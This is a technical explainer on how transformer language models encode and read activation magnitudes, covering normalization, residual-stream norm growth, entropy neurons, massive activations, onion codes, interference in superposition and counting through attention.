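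Real layers depart from this calculation in two ways. A neuron reads the normalized vector with its own weights w, and the gains can be absorbed into them as u = γ ⊙ w. If u has dot products p with v and q with the remainder, the neuron receives

√n · (pa + q) / √(a² + R²)

If p and q are both positive, the fraction rises to a peak at a = pR²/q and then falls. With p = 1, q = 50 and R = 100, it peaks at 1.12 when a = 200 and falls to 1.04 by a = 1000. Interference between directions can thus reduce a later neuron's input as the activation grows.

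The gains also change from layer to layer. In *LayerRoPE*, Srivastava and Kanan (2026) examined 16 language models from nine families and found that the gains before the MLP grow with depth and change direction. In Llama 2 7B, about 99% of the entries rise almost steadily along a shared curve, and the remaining 1% cause the change of direction. Two layers can therefore multiply the same normalized projection by different amounts.

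### Raw projections at different layers

In pre-norm models, the norm of the residual stream usually grows with depth, so raw projections at layer 5 and layer 40 are not directly comparable. Heimersheim and Turner (2023), in *Residual Stream Norms Grow Exponentially over the Forward Pass*, ran dozens of prompts through the 48-layer GPT-2 XL and recorded the norm at each layer and token position. From layer 5 to layer 41, the norm grew by about 4.5% per layer, which compounds to a factor of 4.9. The first token position did not follow this pattern, and they left it out of the averages. In most of the other models they tried, the norm also grew exponentially over long stretches of layers, but in some EleutherAI models it fell in the later layers.

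Suppose a feature has a projection of 10 at layer 5, where the whole vector has a norm of 100. If no layer changes that feature, its projection at layer 41 is still 10, but the norm has grown to about 490, so the feature's share of the norm has dropped from 0.10 to 0.02. A chart of raw projections would show a flat line even though the signal available to later layers had shrunk to a fifth. Conversely, a projection that rises from 10 to 49 over the same layers looks like growing praise or certainty, but its share of the norm is still 0.10.

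Heimersheim and Turner's preferred explanation for the growth is based on normalization. To erase a feature, a layer has to write its exact negative, but the layer receives only the normalized vector. An activation with a = 20 and R = 100 has the same normalized value as one with a = 40 and R = 200, yet the first needs a correction of −20 and the second needs −40. It is easier to write new material at a larger size, which makes the old material relatively smaller. They called this explanation a guess. They had better evidence that at least part of the growth is built into the weights. When they fed normalized random vectors into the MLPs, the outputs still grew at the same rate across layers 30 to 43.

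Newer models show the same trend at different rates. Dhor and Chen (2026), in *Intrinsic Structure*, measured growth by a factor of 4.3 in GPT-2 small, 4.4 in Qwen3-8B-Base and only 1.5 in Gemma-2-2B across the layers they analyzed. There is therefore no reason to expect a raw threshold tuned at one depth of one model to work at another depth or in another model. It also seems that raw length can change a lot without making a model's predictions worse. Srivastava and Kanan trained models of 1.3 billion parameters with a modified set of gains, and these models predicted text better than the corresponding standard models even though the variance of their residual stream was 4 to 100 times as large.

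Some recent models no longer keep a plain running sum of layer outputs. In *Attention Residuals* (2026), the Kimi Team at Moonshot argued that the sum's growing norm progressively dilutes each layer's contribution. They instead compute each layer's input as a weighted combination of earlier outputs, with input-dependent weights. According to *Low-Rank Attention Residuals* (2026), Kimi K3 uses this scheme, with its 93 layers grouped into 8 blocks. In such a model, a feature's raw size can change between layers because the weights change, even if no layer adds to it or subtracts from it.

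Dividing each projection by the norm of its activation vector removes the effect of norm growth and makes comparisons across layers fairer. The layers are still not fully comparable, because their gains and reading weights differ.

### GPT-2 without LayerNorm

One can test how much a network depends on this rescaling by removing it. Heimersheim (2024), in *You can remove GPT2's LayerNorm by fine-tuning*, did so for GPT-2 small by replacing σ, which LayerNorm computes separately for each vector, with a fixed average. This leaves a linear function plus an offset, so the ceiling disappears, and doubling a doubles what the next step receives from it, however large a already is.

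Fixing σ everywhere at once broke the model. Its loss, the average negative logarithm of the probability it gives to the correct next token, stayed far above 20 or became undefined (NaN). Guessing uniformly among GPT-2's roughly 50,000 tokens gives a loss of 10.8. Heimersheim instead fixed one normalization layer at a time and continued training between changes, starting with the inputs to the MLPs, then the inputs to attention, then the final normalization. The first position and the end-of-text token have much larger σ than other tokens, so Heimersheim gave them their own constant until near the end of the procedure. The procedure took about 500 million tokens and two hours on one GPU. The best resulting model had a loss of 3.000 on web text, compared with 2.966 for a GPT-2 small that had the same extra training and kept its LayerNorm, so it gives the correct token about 3% less probability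 on a typical prediction. Its accuracy on HellaSwag, a test of choosing sensible sentence endings, was 29.5%, compared with 30.0% for the model with LayerNorm.

Baroni, Schaeffer and colleagues (2025), in *Transformers Don't Need LayerNorm at Inference Time*, extended the method to GPT-2 XL, with 1.5 billion parameters. They added a penalty during training that pushed σ toward the same value at every position. Kanavalau, Amo Alonso and Lall (2026), in *Gated Normalization Removal and Scale Anchoring in Pre-Norm Transformers*, faded out all the chosen normalization layers together and gradually, with the option of keeping the final one. The losses on web text were:

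| Model | LayerNorm kept | All removed, Baroni and colleagues | All but the final one removed, Kanavalau and colleagues | All removed, Kanavalau and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 Small | 3.013 | 3.080 | 3.058 | 3.069 |
| GPT-2 Medium | 2.739 | 2.764 | 2.755 | 2.772 |
| GPT-2 Large | 2.624 | 2.638 | 2.628 | 2.623 |
| GPT-2 XL | 2.480 | 2.505 | 2.514 | 2.531 |

Removing LayerNorm worsens performance only slightly at every model size. Baroni and colleagues conclude that LayerNorm cannot play a substantial role in language modeling, but their results support a narrower claim, that a retrained network can keep its vectors at similar lengths without LayerNorm. Dividing by a constant then has nearly the same effect as dividing by σ. In ordinary GPT-2 Medium, the norm at the first position jumps from about 500 to 3,600 at an early layer. In the version without LayerNorm, it stays between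 about 300 and 500, close to the norms at other positions. The training penalty encouraged this, but it also happened in runs without the penalty.

Removing LayerNorm also made the models overconfident, and neurons in the last layer that normally adjust confidence through LayerNorm stopped having any effect. On The Pile, a more varied collection of text, GPT-2 XL without LayerNorm had a median loss close to normal (1.09, against 1.01 with LayerNorm), but a handful of sequences with extremely confident wrong predictions raised its average loss to 130. When Kanavalau and colleagues kept the final normalization, they avoided this failure and got a loss of 2.53. They also proved that the final normalization differs from the others because, without it, a model that already ranks the correct token first can lower its loss just by lengthening its last activation vector, which scales up all the scores.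 To remove the final normalization too, they had to add a penalty that kept this vector's length near a fixed target.

Baroni and colleagues also used the models without LayerNorm to check *direct logit attribution*, a standard tool for estimating how much an attention head adds to a token's score. It projects the head's output onto that token's vector, with σ held fixed. They compared these estimates with the actual effect of subtracting the head's output. In GPT-2 small, the average error was 49% of the average effect, and without LayerNorm it was zero. A small change in σ can cause an error this large because it rescales the entire score. Suppose a token has a score of 50, of which a head contributes 0.5, and subtracting the head's output also reduces σ by 1%. The remaining 49.5 becomes 49.5/0.99 = 50, so subtracting the head's output doesn't change the score, although the estimated effect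 is 0.5.

Heimersheim notes that σ varies little between ordinary tokens in GPT-2, so raw projections along a direction at one layer should be roughly proportional to what later steps receive. The exceptions are the first position, the end-of-text token, and any intervention large enough to change σ. All of this evidence comes from GPT-2 and smaller models, and whether σ is as steady in current large models remains to be tested.

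### Which sizes later layers can read

A later layer receives a/‖h‖, the direction's share of the vector, rather than a itself. If a neuron in that layer has an offset and turns on above a threshold, the threshold applies to that share. The longer the rest of the vector is, the more praise it takes to turn the neuron on.

Normalization distorts comparisons within one activation vector less than comparisons between vectors. RMSNorm divides the projections a and b of a vector h onto two directions v and w by the same number, so their ratio does not change when the gains are equal. For example, whether a is more than twice b depends only on the sign of (v − 2w)·h, which stays the same under any positive rescaling. A network could in principle use this to transmit an absolute amount. If b were always 10 before normalization, a later layer could recover a from the ratio a/b, whatever the length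 of h. This requires division, so a single linear probe on normalized activations could not do it exactly.

The raw length of the vector still affects the computation, because each step adds its output to the unnormalized stream. *Scaling Adaptive Depth with Norm-Agnostic Residual Networks* (2026) points out that the same update can change a short vector's direction substantially and a long one's very little. An orthogonal update of length 50 turns a vector of length 100 by 27 degrees and a vector of length 1,000 by 3 degrees. Two activations that are identical after one layer's normalization can therefore differ after the next layer's.

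## When the length of the whole vector carries information

Normalization discards a vector's length before each step, but length can still affect what the step receives. If a component writes into directions that the next step doesn't use, the vector gets longer, and normalization then shrinks everything else in it. Some networks use length in this way. In other cases, researchers can read information from a vector's length, but nobody has shown that the network uses that information.

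### Entropy neurons

The best evidence that language models use length comes from *entropy neurons* in the last MLP layer. Entropy measures how evenly a model spreads probability over the possible next tokens. Gurnee and colleagues named these neurons for affecting entropy more than other neurons do. They have unusually large output weights, yet they add nearly the same amount to every token's score, or *logit*, which leaves the softmax output almost unchanged. Training penalizes large weights, so these weights would probably have shrunk if they did nothing useful.

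Stolfo, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *Confidence Regulation Neurons in Language Models*, found that the neurons act through the final normalization:

1. The neuron adds a vector that lies almost entirely in directions that barely affect the logits. In GPT-2 small, about 12 of the 768 dimensions are like this.
2. The addition makes the whole activation vector longer.
3. The final normalization divides by a larger number, so all the logits shrink by about the same factor.
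4. The softmax turns the smaller logits into more even probabilities, but the most likely token stays the same.

Halving three logits of 4, 2 and 0 changes the probabilities as follows:

| Logits | First token | Second token | Third token |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4, 2, 0 | 86.7% | 11.7% | 1.6% |
| 2, 1, 0 | 66.5% | 24.5% | 9.0% |

To halve the logits, the neuron has to double the norm. If the norm is 100 and none of it lies in the ignored directions, the neuron must write 173 units there, because √(100² + 173²) ≈ 200. Halving the logits raises the loss slightly when the model is right (from 0.14 to 0.41 if the first token is correct) and lowers it much more when the model is wrong (from 4.14 to 2.41 if the third token is correct).

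Stolfo and colleagues separated this route from direct effects on the logits by replacing a neuron's activation with its average value and measuring the change in loss, both with and without the normalization divisor held at its original value. In the example above, holding the divisor fixed would keep the first token at 86.7%. In GPT-2 small, fixing the divisor made no significant difference for 100 randomly chosen neurons, but for six entropy neurons it removed much of the effect, and in some cases nearly all of it. About 80% of the effect passed through normalization in GPT-2 small, Llama 2 7B and Phi-2, but only 30 to 40% did in the Pythia and Gemma models.

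One entropy neuron in GPT-2 small is especially active when text repeats, which is also when the model is most confident. Stolfo and colleagues fed the model passages of 100 tokens, each followed by an exact copy. When they kept the neuron's activation from rising above its average during the copy, entropy fell by up to 70%. On natural text with short repeated phrases, it fell by up to 20%. They traced part of the neuron's input to an attention head that detects repetition. Disabling that head cut the neuron's activation from about 9 to about 4.

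These experiments show that the network uses the vector's length. Confidence falls when a larger share of the vector lies in the ignored directions. Doubling the whole vector would leave the logits unchanged, so the projection onto those directions is a better measure of doubt than the norm.

Later work mostly supports this account. When Baroni and colleagues removed LayerNorm, the entropy neurons stopped working, and the average entropy of GPT-2 Medium's predictions fell from 2.86 to 2.53. They doubt that losing these neurons explains all of the overconfidence. *Dense SAE Latents Are Features, Not Bugs* (2025) reports that some sparse autoencoder latents also point in directions that have almost no direct effect on the logits. Removing one of these latents changed the output entropy far more than removing random directions did, apparently through RMSNorm, but removing others had a negligible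 effect. *Context Copying Modulation* (Tighidet, Mogini and colleagues, 2025) found that entropy neurons suppress copying from the prompt in a range of models, which fits the results on repeated text.

Entropy neurons may not explain why chat models differ in confidence from their base models. *How Post-Training Reshapes LLMs* (2025) found largely the same entropy neurons in both and concluded that they cannot account for the difference. But it identified the neurons from their weights alone, and the same neurons could still be more active in one model than in the other.

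### Massive activations

The largest activations in a language model often carry no information about the text. *Massive Activations in Large Language Models* (Sun, Chen and colleagues, 2024) reports single entries of the residual stream thousands of times larger than the typical entry. In one example from Llama 2 7B, the largest entry was 2,622 and the median was 0.2. At most four entries out of about 40,000 were this extreme. They always occurred in the same two dimensions, at the first token and at the first period or line break. In Mixtral-8x7B, they also occurred at words such as "and" and "of".

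These sizes barely depend on the input. Across 100 texts, the largest entry in Llama 2 7B averaged 2,557, with a standard deviation of 141. Sun and colleagues tested whether that variation matters by changing the massive activations at the layer where they first appear:

| Llama 2 7B | Perplexity on WikiText | Average accuracy on five tests |
|---|---|---|
| Unchanged | 5.47 | 68.95% |
| Massive activations set to zero | infinite | 36.75% |
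| Massive activations set to their averages | 5.47 | 68.94% |

(Perplexity is the exponential of the average loss, so lower is better.) The model performs well only when these entries are large, but its performance doesn't drop when they are the same for every text, so they work as constants. In later layers, attention gives most of its weight to the tokens that carry them and reads nearly the same values from those tokens each time, which adds a fixed offset to its output. When Sun and colleagues trained a GPT-2 model with such an offset built into attention, massive activations did not develop.

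Massive activations can distort projections. Llama 2 7B has 4,096 dimensions, so a typical entry of a random unit direction is about 1/64. A massive activation of 2,557 adds or subtracts about 40 from the projection onto such a direction, whatever the text is about. A researcher who averages projections on a praise direction over all tokens could be measuring mostly this constant. Leaving out the affected tokens avoids the problem, but which tokens those are depends on the model.

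Many newer models still have massive activations. In *A Unified View of Attention and Residual Sinks*, Qiu, Huang and colleagues (2026) found them in DeepSeek-V3 and in Qwen3-235B, where entries at the first token exceeded 1,000. But GPT-OSS, which has a built-in offset in attention, and Qwen3-Next, which can scale attention's output directly, have none. The largest entry in Qwen3-Next was 38.5. According to *A Single Layer to Explain Them All* (2026), massive activations emerge abruptly in a single layer and then keep a stable direction.

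All four models that Qiu and colleagues examined also have a few dimensions that are large at almost every token, which they call *residual sinks*. They argue that residual sinks work much like entropy neurons, by lengthening the vector so that normalization shrinks everything else. The gains support this. In one model, most gains were close to 1, but the gain on the sink dimension fell as low as 0.004. With that gain, an entry of 1,000 would contribute only as much to the normalized vector as an ordinary entry of 4, but it would still increase the divisor.

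Qiu and colleagues tested the idea by training models with 2 billion parameters. Capping all entries of the residual stream at 100 made training fail, and capping them at 1,000 raised the final loss from 1.964 to 1.970. In models that could already scale attention's output directly, adding a small component that rescales the normalized vector reduced the largest entry from 2,800 to 430 and the loss from 1.957 to 1.951. The differences in loss are small, but the results fit the view that large entries are one way to rescale a vector and that a model can do without most of them if it has another way. Qiu and colleagues do not explain why rescaling helps training. Because residual sinks appear regardless of the input, there is little reason to think their size encodes a concept.

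### Word-embedding norms and information gain

The length of a word's vector can measure how informative the word is. Oyama, Yokoi and Shimodaira (2022), in *Norm of Word Embedding Encodes Information Gain*, studied word vectors from the skip-gram method, which trains a vector u for each word to predict the words around it. They define the information gain of a word w as

KL(w) = Σ p(w′|w) log [p(w′|w) / p(w′)]

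Here p(w′) is how common the word w′ is overall, and p(w′|w) is how common it is near w. The sum runs over all words w′. If there were only two possible neighbors, equally common overall but appearing 90% and 10% of the time near w, the information gain would be 0.9 × log 1.8 + 0.1 × log 0.2 = 0.37. The gain would be zero if both were as common near w as they are overall. In a corpus of 17 million words, the information gain was 0.04 for "the" and 10.27 for "dasyprocta", a genus of rodents.

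Length is related to information gain because skip-gram multiplies the baseline frequency of each neighbor by e^(u·v), where v is the neighbor's own vector. If u·v is 1, the factor is 2.7. Doubling the length of u raises it to 7.4. Longer vectors thus push the predicted neighbors further from their ordinary frequencies. For small departures from the baseline, Oyama and colleagues derive

2 KL(w) ≈ (u − ū)ᵀ G (u − ū)

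where ū is the average word vector and G is the covariance matrix of the neighbors' vectors. The right side is a squared length, measured from ū, that gives more weight to directions in which the neighbors' vectors vary more. Even without these corrections, the squared norm fitted information gain well, with an R² of 0.83 for words that occur more than 1,000 times.

Some of this relationship is an artifact of word frequency. A word that occurs ten times has few recorded neighbors, so its neighbor frequencies differ from the baseline by chance. In a randomly shuffled corpus, rare words still had a large information gain, although word order no longer carried information. Oyama and colleagues corrected for this by subtracting a baseline for words of similar frequency. The squared norm then distinguished proper nouns from verbs much better, with the probability that it ranked a random proper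 noun above a random verb rising from 66% to 84%.

The same derivation applies to the last vector of a language model. Oyama and colleagues found an approximately linear relationship in RoBERTa and Llama 2, though it was less clear than for word vectors. They measured the vector's distance from a reference vector chosen to give predictions close to the overall word frequencies. Using distance matters in Llama 2 because the final normalization fixes the vector's length, apart from the gains, while the distance can still vary with the angle between the two vectors.

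A longer vector here goes with more specific predictions, whereas entropy neurons lengthen the vector and make predictions less certain. These findings are compatible because, in a language model, the matrix G measures how much the tokens' output vectors vary in each direction, and it is close to zero in the directions that entropy neurons write to. Length in those directions therefore adds little to information gain.

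A vector's length affects skip-gram's predictions through the dot product, but the model never computes the norm as a separate number. On its own, the norm is mainly useful to someone studying the model, for example to find informative words.

### Position in the variance of attention outputs

Most transformers receive explicit information about each token's position, but language models can work almost as well without it. Chi, Fan and colleagues (2023), in *Latent Positional Information is in the Self-Attention Variance of Transformer Language Models*, showed that attention supplies a position signal even before training. In these models, the token at position m can attend only to itself and earlier tokens. With random weights, attention is spread almost evenly, so its output is roughly an average of m random vectors. Averaging more of them cancels more of the randomness. The variance of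 each entry is

d²σ⁴ / m

where d is the number of dimensions and σ is the standard deviation of the initial weights. With their settings of d = 768 and σ = 0.02, the attention output has a length of about 8.5 at position 1, 0.85 at position 100 and 0.38 at position 500. The signal is therefore strong early in a text but barely distinguishes position 500 from position 501. In models such as BERT, where every token can attend to all the others, the variance is the same everywhere.

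Normalization removes the total length but not the whole signal. The attention output joins a token vector whose length, about 0.55, does not depend on position. Attention contributes 99.6% of the squared length of the sum at position 1, 70% at position 100 and 32% at position 500. Chi and colleagues prove that this leaves a trace in individual entries. After normalization, the variance of an entry is

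(mσ² + s) / (mσ² + d²σ⁴)

where s depends on the attention weights for that entry. If s is 10% larger than d²σ⁴, the variance is 1.10 at position 1, 1.07 at position 100 and 1.03 at position 500.

They also trained a small nonlinear probe to predict positions from a frozen, untrained transformer whose inputs were random vectors. The probe did better than always guessing the middle position, and adding layers improved its predictions. In a trained model, the variance in the lowest layer still fell with position much as the formula predicts, but the variance in higher layers departed from the formula.

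This shows that an observer can recover position, but it remains unclear whether trained models use this signal. Chi and colleagues did not test whether altering the variance makes a model treat a token as earlier or later. *Position Information Emerges in Causal Transformers Without Positional Encodings* (2025) proposes a different source of position information, the similarity between the vectors of nearby tokens. The variance signal may also be hard to use. *Extending the Context of Pretrained LLMs by Dropping Their Positional Embeddings* (2025) found that a transformer without explicit positions had a higher loss than one with them throughout training on 16 billion tokens, and its attention heads were slower to develop preferences for particular positions.

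### Onion representations

Small recurrent networks can store a token's position in the size of an activation along a direction. Csordás, Manning and colleagues (2024), in *Recurrent Neural Networks Learn to Store and Generate Sequences using Non-Linear Representations*, trained gated recurrent units (GRUs) to repeat sequences of up to nine random tokens from a set of 30. A GRU reads one token at a time and updates a single vector, which has to hold the whole sequence by the end of the input.

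They illustrate the method with a toy model in which each token has a vector, and each position's size is 0.4 times that of the one before. The sequence A, B, C becomes

h = 1·A + 0.4·B + 0.16·C

and B, A, C becomes 0.4·A + 1·B + 0.16·C. To repeat A, B, C, the network outputs the token with the largest size, A, and subtracts 1·A. Now B is the largest, so the network outputs B and subtracts 0.4·B, which leaves C. Csordás and colleagues call this an *onion representation* because the network peels off one layer at a time. The factor has to be below 0.5. With 0.4, all later tokens together add up to less than 0.4 + 0.16 + 0.064 + … = 0.67, so they can never outweigh the first.

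If the three token vectors are orthogonal and of length one, a projection of 0.4 onto A means that A came second, and 1.4 means that it came both first and second. This conflicts with the idea that scaling represents intensity, which Olah included in the definition of a linear representation. Multiplying A's part by 0.4 moves A from first to second place rather than making it weaker.

To find out what the GRUs had learned, Csordás and colleagues tried to replace one token in the stored sequence with another. In the linear tests, they looked for a separate set of dimensions for each position, or for each pair of neighboring tokens, and swapped in values from another sequence. In the onion test, they added the difference between the new and old token vectors, scaled according to the position. The table gives the percentage of cases in which the network then produced the intended sequence:

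| Size of the GRU's vector | Separate dimensions per position | Separate dimensions per pair | Onion |
|---|---|---|---|
| 48 | 0 | 1 | 83 |
| 64 | 0 | 1 | 87 |
| 128 | 1 | 54 | 89 |
| 256 | 18 | 97 | 91 |
| 512 | 91 | 100 | 95 |
| 1,024 | 100 | 100 | 94 |

In the two smallest networks, only the onion intervention worked, which is good evidence that these networks use magnitude to keep track of position. When Csordás and colleagues stopped the scale from adapting to the position, the accuracy of the size-64 network fell from 87% to 21%. The onion intervention also worked on large networks that store positions in separate dimensions, so its success alone would not have been enough evidence.

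Ordinary probes rarely decoded this code. At size 64, a linear probe recovered the full sequence 1% of the time and a nonlinear probe 4%, while a probe that identified and removed one token at a time reached 97%. Its classifier normalized the vector before identifying each token, so the identification depended on the tokens' relative sizes, not on the vector's total length.

An onion code needs only 30 directions, whereas giving every combination of token and position its own direction would take about 300. However, the network has to read the tokens of an onion code in order. Csordás and colleagues suspect that similar codes could arise in transformers, but they did not test this. They also do not know how many tokens such a code can hold. The ninth token in the toy model has a size of only 0.4⁸, or about 0.0007, so an error of 0.001 in removing the first eight could hide it.

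## How precisely a size can be written and read

An onion code fails once the error in a reading exceeds the smallest size the network has to detect. Interference between superposed features also causes reading errors in ordinary projections. The size of these errors determines whether a projection can carry a fine-grained amount or little more than a yes or no.

### Noise from other active features

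Suppose one feature has size x along a unit direction v, and k other features are active with size 1 along unit directions u₁, …, u_k. The activation is h = x·v + u₁ + … + u_k, and its projection onto v is

h·v = x + u₁·v + … + u_k·v

Everything after x is error. If the other directions are random, each overlap uᵢ·v is zero on average. Its average square is 1/d, because the d squared entries of a unit vector sum to 1 and each has the same average. If the overlaps are also independent, their variances add, so the error has a standard deviation of √(k/d). *The Ball and the Box* (Li, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) uses the same estimate and derives the exact distribution for directions with random Gaussian entries.

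With k = 100 and d = 4,096, the standard deviation is 10/64, or about 0.16. A sum of many small overlaps is roughly normal, which gives these error rates:

| Other active features | Dimensions | Standard deviation | Wrong side of a threshold at 0.5 | Size read to within 0.05 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 4,096 | 0.05 | almost never | 69% |
| 100 | 4,096 | 0.16 | 0.07% | 25% |
| 400 | 4,096 | 0.31 | 5.5% | 13% |
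| 100 | 16,384 | 0.08 | almost never | 48% |

With 100 other features active, a threshold halfway between 0 and 1 misclassifies whether a feature is present about once in 1,500 readings, but a size on a scale from 0 to 1 is read to within 0.05 of its true value only a quarter of the time. Raising that to 95% would require either about 154,000 dimensions or at most two other active features. Even if the only possible sizes are 0, 0.5 and 1, and each reading is rounded to the nearest one, the middle size is misread 11% of the time.

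Presence also becomes harder when a network has many features to check. Among a million absent features, an error rate of 0.07% gives about 690 false alarms, far more than the 100 features that are really there. For N features in total, Li and colleagues show that getting every one right takes about

d = k(√(2 ln k) + √(2 ln(N − k)))²

dimensions, with the threshold somewhat above 0.5 because absent features are so much more numerous. For 100 active features out of a million, this is about 6,900. At that width, a size still comes out within 0.05 only 32% of the time.

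The calculation assumes that all active features have size 1. For varying sizes, *Emergent phases of superposition* (2026) multiplies the number of active features by their average squared size. If sizes are spread evenly between 0 and 1, the average square is 1/3, the standard deviation falls to 0.09, and 42% of readings are within 0.05 of the true size.

The assumption of independent signs matters more. A hundred overlaps of 1/64 that all had the same sign would add up to 1.6 instead of partly cancelling to 0.16. Li and colleagues prove that an adversary who picks the active features can make interference grow in proportion to k. Ordinary text isn't chosen adversarially, but its topics recur, and film reviews tend to activate the same features about actors and plots. The resulting error along a praise direction is a constant bias that averaging over more reviews will not remove. Where the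 other features do vary independently, averaging over 100 unrelated texts reduces the noise from 0.16 to 0.016, so group averages can look smoothly graded even when single readings are too noisy to rank two texts.

A network can also make a feature more precise by giving it a larger range. If a feature ranges from 0 to 10 while the others stay at 1, an error of 0.16 is 1.6% of its range. But at full size, the feature adds as much noise to every other projection as 100 features of size 1. It also lengthens the vector from about 10 to 14, so normalization shrinks all the other features by 29%.

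### Learned directions and nonlinear readers

Trained networks need not use random directions, but when features far outnumber dimensions, random directions already have close to the lowest possible average squared overlap. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (Shi, Li and colleagues, 2026) reviews a classical bound, which implies that the average squared overlap between N unit directions in d dimensions is at least (N − d)/(d(N − 1)). For 8,192 features in 4,096 dimensions, this minimum is half the average for random directions. For a million features, it is only 0.4% below the random average.

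The larger gains come from choosing which features overlap. Two features that rarely occur together can use opposite directions with little interference if their sizes are never negative, because a ReLU removes the negative projection onto the absent feature's direction. A hundred features that often occur together could all be orthogonal in 4,096 dimensions. But Shi and colleagues describe toy models in which training gives correlated features positively aligned directions, so that they help to reconstruct one another. In such a network, a projection onto the praise direction would depend partly on the features that usually accompany praise.

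A nonlinear readout can remove some of the noise. Shi and colleagues give the example of three features in two dimensions, with directions 120 degrees apart. If one feature is active with size t, its projection onto each of the other two directions is −t/2. A ReLU sets these to zero, so the network recovers t exactly, however large it is. But if two features are active with sizes 1 and 0.6, their readings are 0.7 and 0.1. If all three are active with equal size, the vectors cancel, and the activation is the same as when no feature is active.

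More elaborate readers do far better. Classical results on *compressed sensing*, the recovery of sparse lists from a few measurements, show that one can search for the smallest set of nonnegative sizes that would produce a given activation. In the absence of other noise, this typically recovers every size exactly once d exceeds about 2k ln(N/k). For 100 active features out of a million, that is about 1,800 dimensions. A vector with 4,096 entries can thus contain all 100 sizes exactly, although a single projection recovers each of them only roughly. The limit of 0.16 applies to the reader, and one neuron in the next layer is exactly this kind of reader. (Sparse autoencoders also start from a linear map, and they add errors of their own.)

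Guaranteeing accurate readings for every combination of active features takes many more dimensions. *How Many Features Can a Language Model Store* considers features with any value from −1 to 1 and proves that linear readers can recover all of them to within ε if d is about k² ln N / ε², up to a constant. Halving the permitted error therefore takes four times as many dimensions. The paper also proves that the growth with k² is nearly unavoidable, even for on-off features and even if the reader adds an offset and a ReLU. For 100 active features out of a million and an error of 0.5, its construction needs more than two million dimensions, while giving each feature its own dimension would take only one million. Networks that work with fewer dimensions than the guarantee requires must be relying on the worst combinations being rare.

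### Counting through attention averages

Besides interference, which limits how well a network can read a size, attention limits which sizes it can write. An attention head computes a weighted average, which does not depend on how many items went into it. Yehudai, Kaplan and colleagues (2024) illustrate this in *When Can Transformers Count to n?* with a text written twice in a row. Every token count doubles, but an attention layer without position information gives the same output, so it can represent the proportion of tokens that are "a" but not their number.

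A fixed reference token solves this. Suppose a head attends equally to every "a" and to one marker at the start of the text. With n copies of "a", the marker receives a weight of 1/(n + 1), and if its vector contains a direction that no other token uses, the projection onto that direction is 1/(n + 1) too:

| Copies of "a" | 1 | 2 | 3 | 9 | 10 | 99 | 100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Projection | 0.50 | 0.33 | 0.25 | 0.100 | 0.091 | 0.0100 | 0.0099 |

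The projection now encodes the count, but it falls as the count rises, and by less each time. Going from 1 to 2 changes it by 0.17, while going from 99 to 100 changes it by 0.0001. Giving the marker more attention makes the steps larger at high counts and smaller at low ones. If the marker gets 100 times the weight of each "a", the projection is 100/(100 + n), and the step from 99 to 100 grows to 0.0025, which is still far smaller than interference of 0.16.

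Yehudai and colleagues describe a similar mechanism in which the last token attends to all its own copies, including itself. With c copies, each gets a weight of 1/c, and a position marker lets the MLP read the last token's weight. The MLP must then invert 1/c to recover c. ReLU units can only approximate this curve with straight pieces, and the number of units needed grows with the length of the text. Checking only whether c is greater than five takes one unit with a threshold.

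If a model has at least as many dimensions as its vocabulary has tokens, it can instead give each token its own axis and recover the counts from the average and the length of the text. With fewer dimensions, the tokens' directions overlap and interfere with each other's counts. For example, when a model counts one word among 1,000 other tokens in 4,096 dimensions, the error has a standard deviation of about half a count if the other tokens are all different. If they are all the same word, that word's overlap of roughly 1/64 with the counted word is added 1,000 times, which gives an error of about 16.

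Number formats also limit precision. Many language models compute in bf16, which keeps only two to three significant digits. If a network stores 1/(n + 1) as a single bf16 number, some neighboring counts are stored as the same value from about n = 180. *Transformers need glasses!* (Barbero, Banino and colleagues, 2024) proves a more general result. If position information fades with distance, the final activations for a text and for the same text with its last token repeated get arbitrarily close as the text grows, and rounding eventually makes them equal.

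The counting experiments only partly fit this theory. Yehudai and colleagues trained small transformers with 16 to 64 dimensions to count tokens. Errors rose with the size of the vocabulary until the models did no better than guessing the average count, and wider models reached that point at larger vocabularies. But among four pretrained models with 2 to 4 billion parameters, Qwen 2.5 and Phi 3.5 made much smaller errors than Gemma 2 and Llama 3.2, so training matters as well as geometry. When Barbero and colleagues asked Gemini 1.5 for the last digit of a string of ones ending in a zero, it began to answer "one" at about 300 digits. A hint to check carefully helped significantly, so the zero had not disappeared from the activations. All these models date from 2024.

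Yehudai and colleagues also prove a lower bound on the counting error for transformers of any depth, but it is weak at realistic widths. It depends on how much the network can amplify a small difference between two token vectors. With 4,096 dimensions, a vocabulary of 100,000, token vectors of length 1 and an amplification of at most 1,000, the bound rules out exact counting only for texts of more than about 700,000 tokens. A network can also spread a count over several directions, as one of Anthropic's models does with character counts, which lie along a curve.

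### On-off and continuous features

An MLP unit can clean up interference, but it changes sizes in the process. A unit that computes ReLU(p − 0.3) silences most noise from absent features when the standard deviation is 0.16. It also turns projections of 0.5 and 1 into 0.2 and 0.7, so the second is now 3.5 times the first instead of twice. Two units together can remove the noise on active features as well:

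10·ReLU(p − 0.45) − 10·ReLU(p − 0.55)

This is 0 for any projection below 0.45 and 1 for any above 0.55. It repairs an on-off feature perfectly but destroys information in a graded one, because mild praise of 0.6 and extreme praise of 1 both come out as 1.

Most of the theory of how networks compute with superposed features relies on repairs of this kind. *Mathematical Models of Computation in Superposition* (Hänni, Mendel and colleagues, 2024) shows how a layer can compute whether both features in each pair are present, using far fewer neurons than there are pairs. Small reading errors can grow exponentially if such layers are stacked, so Hänni and colleagues insert error-correction layers that round the features back toward 0 and 1. They consider only on-off features and leave continuous ones to future work. *On the Complexity of Neural Computation in Superposition* (Adler and Shavit, 2024)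 also deals with Boolean functions, as do Li and colleagues. None of these results shows that a network can carry a graded amount through many layers of computation in superposition.

If language models use error correction, small differences in a projection may have no effect on their output. Hänni and colleagues cite experiments on GPT-2 small in which small changes to an activation barely altered the output, and call this weak evidence of error correction. *Near-Floor Geometry Is Generic* (2026) mentions newer perturbation experiments that suggest large language models correct specific features. Neither result implies that larger differences in size are lost.

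Some later work treats continuous values. Researchers at Apollo Research showed how to pack many small networks, which need not be Boolean, into one large one, limited by the total number of parameters. *Compressed Computation under $L^4$ Loss is likely Computation in Superposition* (Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim, 2026) describes training a network with 50 neurons to compute the ReLU of each of 100 inputs. Each input was zero 98% of the time and otherwise took a random value between −1 and 1. When training minimized the squared error, the network computed 50 of the functions perfectly and ignored the rest. When training minimized the fourth power of the error, which penalizes large errors more heavily, the network computed all 100 approximately.

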